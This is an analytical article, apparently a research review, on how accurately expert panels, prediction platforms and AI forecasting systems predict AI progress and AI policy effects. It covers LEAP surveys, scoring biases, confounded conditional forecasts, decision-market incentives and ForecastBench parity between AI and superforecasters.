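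The 2030 forecast is still open. In the only previous case, the Clay Institute took more than seven years after publication to award the prize, so recognition by 2030 is far from certain. Suppose an expert thought there was a 40% chance that AI would solve a problem in time and a 50% chance that the institute would then recognise it by 2030. That expert would answer 20%, as would someone who ignored the rules and put the chance of a solution at 20%. Their views of AI differ by a factor of two, and the published median can't distinguish them. (Mayland, who knew the rules, answered 40%.)

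The experts' reasons are more informative than the score will be. According to LEAP, those who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and its partners were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Others ignored the claim or dismissed it as publicity. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. Hassabis's statement was the better guide here. His timing was right to within a few months, though a rival company solved one first.

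AI researchers in general seem to have been further off than LEAP's panel. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. If the chance of success was the same every year, that forecast implied about a 4% chance by September 2026.

### What one scorer chose to count

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the source of that survey result, Benjamin Todd compared many forecasts with 18 months of events. Todd writes about AI and sits on LEAP's panel. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimated that things the leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

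| Forecast | Forecaster | Forecast value | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (a programming test), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | Most LEAP panellists | 3 hours | Passed by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most LEAP panellists | 4% | 5.7% |
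| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The two benchmark forecasts in the table are Todd's own. He was more optimistic than most of the panel on both, so the typical panellist was further off. The FrontierMath comparison also depends on which of the test's tiers are counted, since the hardest problems are in a separate tier. AI Digest's respondents had expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd's forecast was much lower, even though he made it later and for a date a year further on. Either AI Digest's respondents forecast this question much better, or the two surveys counted the score differently.

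Most of Todd's comparisons use forecasts that were not yet due when he wrote in October 2026, which biases the result. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives a 30% chance to each of 100 events happening by the end of 2030. If the 30 events that do happen come at an even pace over five years, six will happen in the first year. The other 94 can't count as failures yet because they still have four years left. Someone who scores only the settled questions will find that all six events happened and conclude that 30% was much too low.

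*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows the same distortion in real data from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. In a sample of 2,018 events, including the 35 that had settled before their scheduled date raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.5 percentage points. Such early cases are the majority in Todd's article, compared with under 2% of the Metaculus sample.

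The bias is probably modest for the forecasts about the end of 2026, which had only two months left to run, but it matters more for forecasts about 2030. A record score can't fall, so a forecast that AI has already passed is certainly too low, while forecasts that prove too high will be counted later. Todd says he may have been too high in expecting the leading companies to have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026.

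The same bias affects the 2022 tournament. Participants had to name the year in which AI would win an olympiad gold medal, so that question could settle by 2025 only if AI won. Without that question, the average probability for the AI outcomes rises from 9.7% to 12.2% for superforecasters and from 24.6% to 30% for experts. Both groups still look too cautious, but slightly less so.

Todd's choice of subjects also matters, because he concentrated on benchmarks and revenue, where growth was fastest. He acknowledges that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and national output so far. LEAP also asked about AI-discovered drugs, electricity use and driverless taxis, and the first of those forecasts are for 2027. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips that year, up from about 0.3% at the end of 2024. Mayland thought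 2.2% more likely because of regulation and the time it takes to enter each new city. If he is right, the panel will have overestimated progress on driverless taxis.

The forecast for work tasks, one of the few that was fully due, is hard to judge. LEAP's organisers had given panellists the early 2% figure, so those who answered 4% expected the share to double. The revised study put the starting share near 4%. If the 5.7% figure uses the same measure, the share grew by only about 40%, and the panel underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth.

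Company leaders' forecasts are the hardest to score because leaders rarely give probabilities, they choose when to speak, and people remember the bold predictions that came true. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, but we can't tell from one success how many of Schmidt's other predictions failed. It is too early to check most of the leaders' best-known forecasts, which predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

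Even people who publicly expected extreme progress made errors in both directions. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, Todd reports that events overall have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

### Why many questions can amount to one test

When AI developers find a better way to train models, scores rise together in mathematics, programming and computer use. Epoch AI notes that results on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they all measure the same underlying ability. If the errors of five forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, then by the formula for correlated experts, the five provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasts.

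The evidence that superforecasters were biased in the 2022 tournament is much stronger if the three benchmark questions were independent. If the published percentages are treated as the chances each panel gave to scores at least as high as the actual ones, a calibrated panel's percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The superforecasters' average was 12.2%. A calibrated panel would have an average that low about 0.8% of the time if the questions were independent, which would be strong evidence of bias, but about 12% of the time if the scores always moved together. For the experts, the corresponding figures are about 12% and 30%, so their forecasts are not clearly biased on either assumption.

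The same caution applies to the good results on AI Digest's benchmarks. Those respondents may have understood AI well, or they may have made one correct guess, that 2025 would be a fast year, which made most of their benchmark forecasts look good.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low, and both may also apply to other panellists. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. If most of a panel makes the same compromise, their forecasts will be right or wrong together, depending on the actual pace of progress.

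The other reason is that he misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because the odds of solving a problem roughly double in both cases. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40%, leaving out the early o3 result, so the odds rose about 33-fold, or five doublings. If the odds kept rising at that pace, the score would reach about 90% after nine more months, while a straight line through the same two scores would reach only 69%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%. This is one test chosen with hindsight, but it shows how a panel that draws straight lines can be badly wrong about many benchmarks at once.

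Because of this, forecasts that cover more separate periods are better evidence of a panel's accuracy than forecasts that cover more questions. The tournament, the AI Digest survey and LEAP together cover about four years, and AI progressed quickly for nearly all of that time, so nobody yet knows how these panels would perform if progress stalled.

### How LEAP's panel changed its mind

LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was the first to show how panellists had responded to this progress. Their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose slightly on the ten-point scale. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among all participants, 74% stayed within one point of their forecast from nine months earlier, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

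The change is easier to see in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade", comparable to credit cards, to "technology of the century".

Superforecasters also seem to have lost their earlier caution about AI ability. Their median year for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, while the experts' was 2050. Their median year for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

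The panel may not have moved far enough. Eighteen days after the survey opened, AI had already made nearly 90% of the progress on software tasks that the median expert expected by the end of the year, measured in doublings of task length. New results for this test appear only when its makers evaluate a new model, so a long pause could have followed. But in October Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track.

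Small revisions to a forecast for 2040 may still be sensible, since AI's impact depends on how businesses and governments use it as well as on test scores. Tracking the direction of revisions over several years would be one way to check. A panel that uses all the available evidence should be about as likely to revise down as up, so one that keeps revising in the same direction is reacting too slowly. LEAP has repeated this question only once so far, which is not enough to tell.

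### Do large forecasting platforms do better?

Platforms where anyone can forecast have much longer records than expert panels. Metaculus staff reviewed the site's resolved AI questions and reported that the community's forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions had a Brier score of 0.207. A version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. Both beat the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but that is an easy baseline. If only 30% of the events had happened, always answering 30% would have scored 0.21. The community did better on 88 questions with numerical answers, with an error score of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers.

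With 64 questions, luck affects the score a lot. The reviewers simulated a community with perfectly calibrated forecasts and found that it would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The results are therefore consistent with good calibration but don't establish it.

A far larger study has since tested calibration across twelve subjects and periods from hours to years. *The knowability of the future* is the first version of a paper that Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published in *PNAS* in October 2026. They used about a million resolved questions from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold), where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Overall, the forecasts were highly calibrated.

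The published abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), also reports systematic errors in some important subjects. According to a Russian-language news report, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms overestimated the chance of events in technology, war and international relations, and underestimated it in elections. Opposite errors like these can cancel out in the total. If forecasters give a 40% chance to each of 100 technology events and 100 election events, and 30 of the technology events and 50 of the election events happen, the combined forecasts look perfectly calibrated even though they were too high for technology and too low for elections.

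The finding on technology can be true even though the AI panels expected too little progress. Technology questions on these platforms may be about whether a company will release a product by a certain date, and companies are often late. Such delays don't affect forecasts of benchmark scores. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament also erred in both directions, too low for AI and too high for climate technology.

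Decker (2026) objects in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. The study partly answers this objection. According to NEWSru.co.il, the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life and later became more accurate mainly because participants got better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

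This record is a poor guide to how accurate a panel on AI in 2035 would be. Traders can correct a price until a question closes and profit from one another's errors, while a rapid panel answers once. Sarma and colleagues accept that the platforms are well calibrated on short-term, clearly defined questions, but doubt whether this extends to distant, vague ones such as the arrival of AGI.

### Panels that answer in minutes

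No live expert panel that answers within minutes appears to have published a calibration record on AI. Unanimous AI's five-minute discussions are the closest in format, but they were about sport. The forecasters who met on Sunday calls discussed AI but did not publish scores. LEAP's experts work alone and have weeks to reply.

Without such a record, an organiser can't correct for a panel's usual bias. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives an example of the correction a record allows. The group, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, publishes its experts' median forecasts alongside a version adjusted for their pessimism.

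An organiser could start building a track record for AI forecasts quite quickly. A live panel that met monthly and answered ten questions at each meeting, all due within three months, would have 90 resolved forecasts by the end of its first year, but all of them would be about the same year.

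## How well can panels judge what an AI policy will do?

A panel can forecast whether a government will adopt an AI policy, and an organiser can score that forecast once the deadline passes. A forecast of the policy's effects is much harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. Whether the policy is a good idea depends partly on values, so no later event can settle that question.

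A minister considering a licensing law for the most capable AI systems might ask a panel how likely parliament is to pass the law by 2028, how likely a major AI accident is by 2033 if it passes, and whether the government should support it. The answers may look equally reliable on a summary page, but only the forecast about parliament is easy to check.

### Will the government act?

In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of such a restriction at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

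Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rules excluded this event because Anthropic had already released the models. Many readers of the forecast would have thought it relevant, as with the event excluded from the Millennium Prize question. The panellists who expected a late restriction gave a useful reason. They argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product and not its release, which fits what happened in June.

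A question's deadline can matter as much as its wording. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) covered restrictions on generative AI before 2026. (An API is a connection through which other software can use a model.) The 93 forecasters gave a combined probability of 1.9%. That may have been reasonable for the deadline, but it gave little warning of the directive that came in June 2026.

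Rapid panels have also tried such questions. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The participants used the IDEA protocol to estimate the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Their central forecast was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. A Brier score would use only the 34%, but the interval matters for planning. The organisers concluded that policymakers should prepare for both government-led and private development.

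Questions about whether a policy will be adopted suit forecasters because someone can check the forecasts against the outcome. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute argued at a June 2026 conference, covered by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), that researchers should instead start with the questions policymakers care about. A minister who already has the votes to pass a law wants to know what the law will do, and has little use for a forecast of whether it will pass.

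### Why a useful law can look harmful

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event assuming another occurs. An organiser might ask a panel for the chance of a major AI accident if a licensing law passes, and the chance if it doesn't. The difference between the two answers isn't necessarily the law's effect.

That would be correct if the law's passing gave no other information about the world. But governments often act after something has gone wrong. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI incident before parliament votes. An incident would make the law much more likely to pass and would also show that AI systems are more dangerous than people thought.

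| | After an incident | Without an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of a later major accident without the law | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of a later major accident with the law | 40% | 8% |

The law reduces the chance of a major accident by a fifth in both situations. If parliament were certain to pass it, the overall chance would be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 8%, or 17.6%. If parliament were certain to reject it, the overall chance would be 22%. The law therefore reduces the overall chance by 4.4 percentage points.

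Now consider what a perfectly informed panel would answer. The law passes after an incident with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and without one with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so its total chance of passing is 31%. The two conditional forecasts are:

P(accident | law) = (0.24 × 40% + 0.07 × 8%) / 0.31 = 33%

P(accident | no law) = (0.06 × 50% + 0.63 × 10%) / 0.69 = 13%

Both forecasts are right, but subtracting one from the other wrongly suggests that the law makes an accident about 19 percentage points more likely. The law looks harmful because it passes mainly in the dangerous situation. Statisticians call this confounding, and a better panel or a better way of averaging forecasts would not remove it.

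The organiser can reduce the problem by asking for separate forecasts with and without an incident and weighting them by the chance of an incident. In the example, this recovers the true reduction of 4.4 points. But the method works only if nothing else affects both the law and the later risk. If parliament is also more likely to pass the law when companies are releasing systems quickly, the organiser has to divide the questions again. Each division doubles the number of answers needed, and the experts may not think of every relevant factor.

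Another option is to ask directly about the law's effect, for example by telling the panel to imagine that a coin toss decides the vote. The answer is more useful to the minister, though experts may still picture the circumstances in which such a law usually passes.

Experts also need to know how a policy works. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) gives the example of a ban on high-cholesterol foods. Knowing that cholesterol and heart disease are correlated lets someone predict how the ban will change what people eat, but not how it will change the rate of heart disease. Similarly, a panel could predict that an AI licensing law will lead to more safety tests without knowing whether the tests prevent accidents.

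### Only half the forecast gets a score

If the law passes, the organiser can score each expert's forecast of an accident with the law, but not the forecast without it, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law. An expert who put the risk at 33% with the law and 90% without it would be implying that the law greatly reduces the risk. That expert would get the same score as a colleague who answered 33% and 13%, which implies that the law increases the risk. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) therefore distinguishes accuracy about conditions that can occur from accuracy about conditions that cannot.

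When a panel forecasts what will happen with and without a law, its forecasts may also affect which of the two can be checked. If parliament rejects the law because of them, nobody will learn whether the panel was right about what the law would have done.

A long record would help somewhat. If each proposed law had a 31% chance of passing, the organiser would need forecasts on about 160 laws to be able to score 50 forecasts of what happens when a law passes. Even a good record would show only that these conditional forecasts were accurate, and accurate forecasts misled the minister in the example.

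Rewarding experts for accuracy can make their forecasts worse if a government uses those forecasts to choose a policy. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two laws the panel considers more likely to meet its target. The panel currently gives law A an 80% chance and law B 50%. One expert knows the right figures are 80% and 75%, and will earn a reward for improving on the panel's Brier score for the law that the government adopts.

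If the expert honestly raises B to 75%, the government still picks A, and the expert earns nothing because the panel was already right about A. If the expert exaggerates and says 81%, the government picks B, which is the worse law, and the expert profits from an expected improvement of (0.50 − 0.75)² − (0.81 − 0.75)², or about 0.059.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the usual solution, which is to give every option some chance of being chosen. The government might pick the law with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and divide each forecast's score by the chance of picking that law. The expert then expects to gain 0.0625 by being honest, slightly more than the 0.059 from exaggerating.

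The drawback is that the government must sometimes choose an option it believes is worse, which few parliaments would accept. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests avoiding this by having experts forecast stand-ins for the consequences, which the organiser can score whichever option the government chooses. For AI laws, the stand-in could be the results of a small trial of each law's safety tests. The government could then always pick the option with the better forecast, provided the trial is a good guide to what the law would do nationally.

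### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

LEAP's ninth wave included forecasts conditional on slow or rapid AI progress, but not on laws. The median expert expects Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is rapid by 2030, and $46 billion if it is slow. Experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one.

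The differences reflect more than the effects of rapid progress. The median expert also expected cybercrime losses in 2026 to be $31 billion in the rapid scenario and $25 billion in the slow one, although AI systems built in 2030 can't affect losses in 2026. Rapid progress by 2030 would suggest that AI is already improving quickly, and perhaps that companies are less careful or investors more generous. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that the scenarios help to "partially identify" the added risk.

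Confounding matters less when a government observes the condition instead of choosing it. For example, a government may want to know how worried to be if an AI system passes a certain test. The result can be a useful warning even if it doesn't cause the danger.

METR ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The organisers defined this as two years with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with efficiency gains from better methods.

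| Supposition | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap between the groups shrinks from 12 points to 2.5, so a government could learn a lot from watching for such a result. But neither group thought they would learn much from AI beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

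The groups disagreed far more about what a threefold acceleration would do to society. They considered four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. Without any assumption about the pace of AI progress, the experts' median probability was above 18% for all four events, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. As with Karger and colleagues' economists, much of the disagreement seems to be about AI's effects and not only about how fast it will improve.

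The participants may have been imagining different things, though. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. A condition such as "if a licensing law passes" leaves even more room for interpretation, since one expert may picture strict inspections and another an annual form for companies to fill in.

METR calls the results only suggestive. Some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so one more person could have changed a median substantially. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR acknowledges that the group was not representative of AI experts.

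### The Swift Centre's forecast of deliberate delays

A panel forecast published in December 2026 came closer to addressing what AI policy will do. Macroscopic Ventures, a funder, commissioned forecasters from the Swift Centre to estimate how likely deliberate pacing was to delay TED-AI, meaning AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Pacing includes both government rules and voluntary slowdowns by companies. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that the panel gave a 19% chance that pacing would cause a delay of a year or more.

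This figure combines a forecast of whether anyone will slow AI down with a forecast of how much difference a slowdown will make. Only the decision to slow down is easy to observe. Suppose the government halts large training runs for 14 months and TED-AI arrives in 2031. To know whether the halt caused a year's delay, the organiser would have to know when TED-AI would have arrived without it. If researchers used the halt to find better training methods, the delay could be only six months.

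The forecasters also disagreed about the chance that government rules would cause a delay of at least a month. Four answered 25% to 30%, and four answered 55% to 70%. Reporting only the average would hide this split, because the average of those eight answers is between 40% and 50%, where none of the answers fell. The lower group tended to expect TED-AI sooner, which would leave governments less time to act.

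The forecasters also disagreed widely about how long a delay would last, putting the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years at anywhere from 17% to 80%. Multiplied by the headline 19%, those estimates imply a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone and how likely the two countries were to make a deal, which would be more useful for a minister to know than the average.

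Oscar added the panel's delays to another group's forecasts of when TED-AI would arrive, which made the median date seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI is near or far away. Oscar doubts this, because governments would have more time to pass laws if TED-AI were far away. If Oscar is right, the calculation overstates how much pacing would delay the earliest arrival dates, which worry people most.

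Oscar also warns about confounding. Dangerous AI is more likely to cause a frightening accident first, and such an accident makes a long slowdown more likely, so the worlds without a slowdown are safer than they seem. Someone who estimates the risk in an average world with a slowdown and an average world without one, then weights the two by the chance of a slowdown, will overestimate the total risk.

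In the licensing example, weighting the average risks of 17.6% with the law and 22% without it by the 31% chance that it passes gives a total risk of 20.6%, instead of the actual 19.5%. The conditional forecasts of 33% if the law passes and 13% if it doesn't give the right total, even though they are useless for judging the law. An organiser has to decide beforehand whether the panel is estimating overall risk or advising on a choice, because the two need different questions.

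### How well do experts predict experiments?

Randomised experiments are the best available test of whether experts can predict what a policy does. They assign treatment at random, which avoids confounding, and they show what happens both with and without the treatment, though to different people.

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how 15 financial and psychological incentives would change people's performance on a task that took effort. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. As a group, the experts were more accurate than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. The experts' citations, academic rank, field and experience of similar work did not predict their accuracy.

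In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined all 100 projects that researchers posted on a forecasting website between 2020 and 2024. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Expertise in the relevant field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

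Other comparisons have found the same optimism. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists predicted no better than simple rules, and often worse, partly because they overestimated the effects of interventions. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters remained too optimistic even when the researchers told them a pilot had found no effect. Self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to that information.

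Overestimating the effects of policies does less harm when a government is choosing between two of them than when it is deciding whether to adopt one at all. Suppose a panel expects licensing to cut accidents by 30% and compulsory audits to cut them by 20%, while the true figures are 15% and 10%. The panel has still picked the better policy. But if licensing is worth adopting only if it cuts accidents by at least 20%, the same forecasts will lead the government to adopt a law it should have rejected.

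Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested how well experts choose between policies, using over 9,000 predictions of the results of randomised trials. The policies included training programmes and ways to increase vaccination. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, gives these results:

| Who made the forecast | How often they picked the better of two policies |
|---|---|
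| One expert | 65% |
| Average of 10 experts | 83% |
| Average of 30 experts | 86% |

Ten experts were much better than one, but adding another twenty made little difference. If every expert had an independent 65% chance of being right about each pair, a majority vote would be right about 83% of the time with ten experts and 95% with thirty. Otis averaged forecasts instead of counting votes, so the comparison is rough, but thirty experts fell short of 95%, as one would expect if experts share errors about some policies.

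*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025), a review of 104 papers, reached a more cautious conclusion. It found that some ways of combining forecasts identified the better policy more often than guessing would.

| Money in the wallet | Economists' forecast of the return rate | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

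The economists predicted exactly how often people would return the fullest wallets, which held $94, but they were wrong about the effect of money. They expected people to return these wallets slightly less often than emptier ones, but people returned them much more often. Someone who checked only the $94 forecast would have thought the economists understood the situation perfectly. A scored forecast about a law can mislead in the same way, because it tests only what happens with the law in place, not the difference the law makes.

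The mix of experts may affect which mistakes a panel makes. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive* compares 14,076 forecasts with the results of an experiment on 32,059 people, which tested 75 possible effects of efforts to reduce political hostility and support for undemocratic practices and violence. Academics were better at recognising measures that would not work, and practitioners were better at recognising those that would. A panel of only academics might therefore reject too many useful policies, while a panel of only practitioners might approve too many useless ones.

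These results carry over to AI laws only in part. The experiments mostly test small, well-defined treatments whose effects appear within months or a few years, and there are often similar earlier studies. An AI law works through regulators, courts and companies, which may comply, lobby for exemptions or move abroad. Other countries may respond too. Parliament can also amend the law after the panel has answered. The tendency to expect too much may well carry over, since people who study a policy often have reasons to believe in it, but nobody has measured its size for AI laws and so an organiser can't correct for it. (Large language models can now also forecast effects of this kind, and Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, found that they beat simple benchmarks.)

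### Panels that do not try to forecast

Two experts can agree about what a law will do and still disagree about whether to pass it. Suppose both accept that licensing lowers the chance of a major accident by 4.4 percentage points and forces half of all small AI firms to close. One may think the added safety is worth the closures, while the other may think licensing gives a few large companies too much power. Averaging their recommendations would not resolve this disagreement.

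A Policy Delphi treats such disagreement as its main result. The organisers try to bring out the options and the arguments for each, whereas an ordinary Delphi leads the panel to one answer. In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi on European AI governance, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. In all, 29 took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second.

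Respondents rated several statements about the future on two five-point scales, one for likelihood and one for desirability, which separated their forecasts from their wishes. For example, 86% thought strong global institutions for governing AI would be desirable by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely. Respondents also considered greater citizen participation much more desirable than likely. Asking only whether the EU "should expect" such measures would have mixed the two kinds of judgment.

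The study's measure of consensus can count neutral answers as agreement. Ojanen and colleagues counted how many respondents chose either of two neighbouring points on the scale, and called 80% or more high consensus. By that rule, the panel reached high consensus that governments were unlikely to restrict large AI models severely in the next few years. But the 82% total combined 41% who chose "unlikely" with 41% who chose the neutral middle point.

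The panel's makeup may also have increased its faith in formal regulation, as Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself, but only one of the 19 respondents worked in industry. The panel broadly agreed that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, will stay useful only if authorities have enough resources to enforce it. That causal claim is plausible, but the survey shows only that these experts believe it.

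The Clark Center at the University of Chicago takes a quicker approach, asking prominent economists whether they agree with short statements about economic policy. It publishes each economist's name, answer and confidence rating, so readers can see whether the profession is divided and who is on each side. But two economists can agree that a law would "substantially" reduce accidents while expecting very different reductions. The centre also publishes results weighted by confidence, which is questionable if DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding about confidence applies to economists' views on policy.

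Well-known experts may prefer vague statements to probabilities. Philip Tetlock, who led much of the research on superforecasters, told a conference covered by Harvard Kennedy School that prominent people gain little from giving explicit numbers, because they can at best match less famous forecasters and they lose status if they are wrong. He said people use phrases such as "a distinct possibility" for anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

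Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls for a slower, more deliberate process led by NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. He argues that AI researchers have many ways to produce evidence and a few to summarise it, but no established way to work out what they agree on. He defines scientific consensus as general agreement that rests on rigorous evidence built up over time, so a quick poll would not be enough.

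His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its authors try to reach agreement through argument instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities and can record dissent. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the evidence. The IPCC says its work is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it.

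The IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years, and an AI report on that schedule would be out of date before it appeared. Bommasani therefore proposes smaller trials, such as a working group that meets through the year, a public debate at the conference, and surveys before and after it to show whether researchers' views had moved closer together. But the experiments on social influence found that people can converge without becoming more accurate.

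Critics of the IPCC have also argued that seeking consensus favours expected outcomes, on which scientists can agree, and plays down extreme ones. Bommasani accepts this criticism and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus report on AI could therefore give the least information about the dangers that a government most needs to prepare for, unless it also gave the range of views.

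Some AI researchers will object that NeurIPS should stay out of policy, or that researchers disagree too much for the effort to succeed. Bommasani replies that climate scientists once disagreed strongly too, and that people with opposing views can still agree on how to measure something. NeurIPS also depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, which has an interest in the result. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this, as they do when the conference reviews papers.

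His proposal is most convincing for narrow technical questions. Some governments have used the computing power needed to train a model to decide which developers must follow extra rules. An American order under President Biden, for example, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Researchers disagree about how well computing power predicts danger, but they can test this by comparing it with what the trained models can do. Where to set the threshold also depends on how much work a government is willing to impose on companies whose models prove harmless.

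## Can AI forecasters check or replace a human panel?

On short-term questions with clear answers, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. An organiser can therefore get a good second opinion on many of a panel's forecasts within minutes. There is much less evidence on how accurate AI forecasters are on distant or conditional questions, which panels on AI policy often face.

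An AI forecaster is usually a program that combines one or more large language models with a search tool. Cassi AI's system, one of the best, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. Ordinary chatbots are less accurate, but Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

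### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so they can't look up the answers. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best AI model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against the model's 0.101. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that human benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030.

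In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi AI's system, the p-value was 0.41, so the data gave almost no evidence that its accuracy differed from theirs. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI outperforming superforecasters.

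The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, so they can only be compared indirectly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, explains that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. To compare them with newer AI systems on platform questions, the institute subtracts the squared error of the platform's own forecast from each forecaster's squared error. On the 57 resolved platform questions, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the platforms 0.100, a difference of −0.017. On later questions, the difference for Cassi AI's system was −0.022. Its lead of 0.005 is small compared with the uncertainty in the superforecasters' figure, which has a 95% interval from −0.035 to −0.002.

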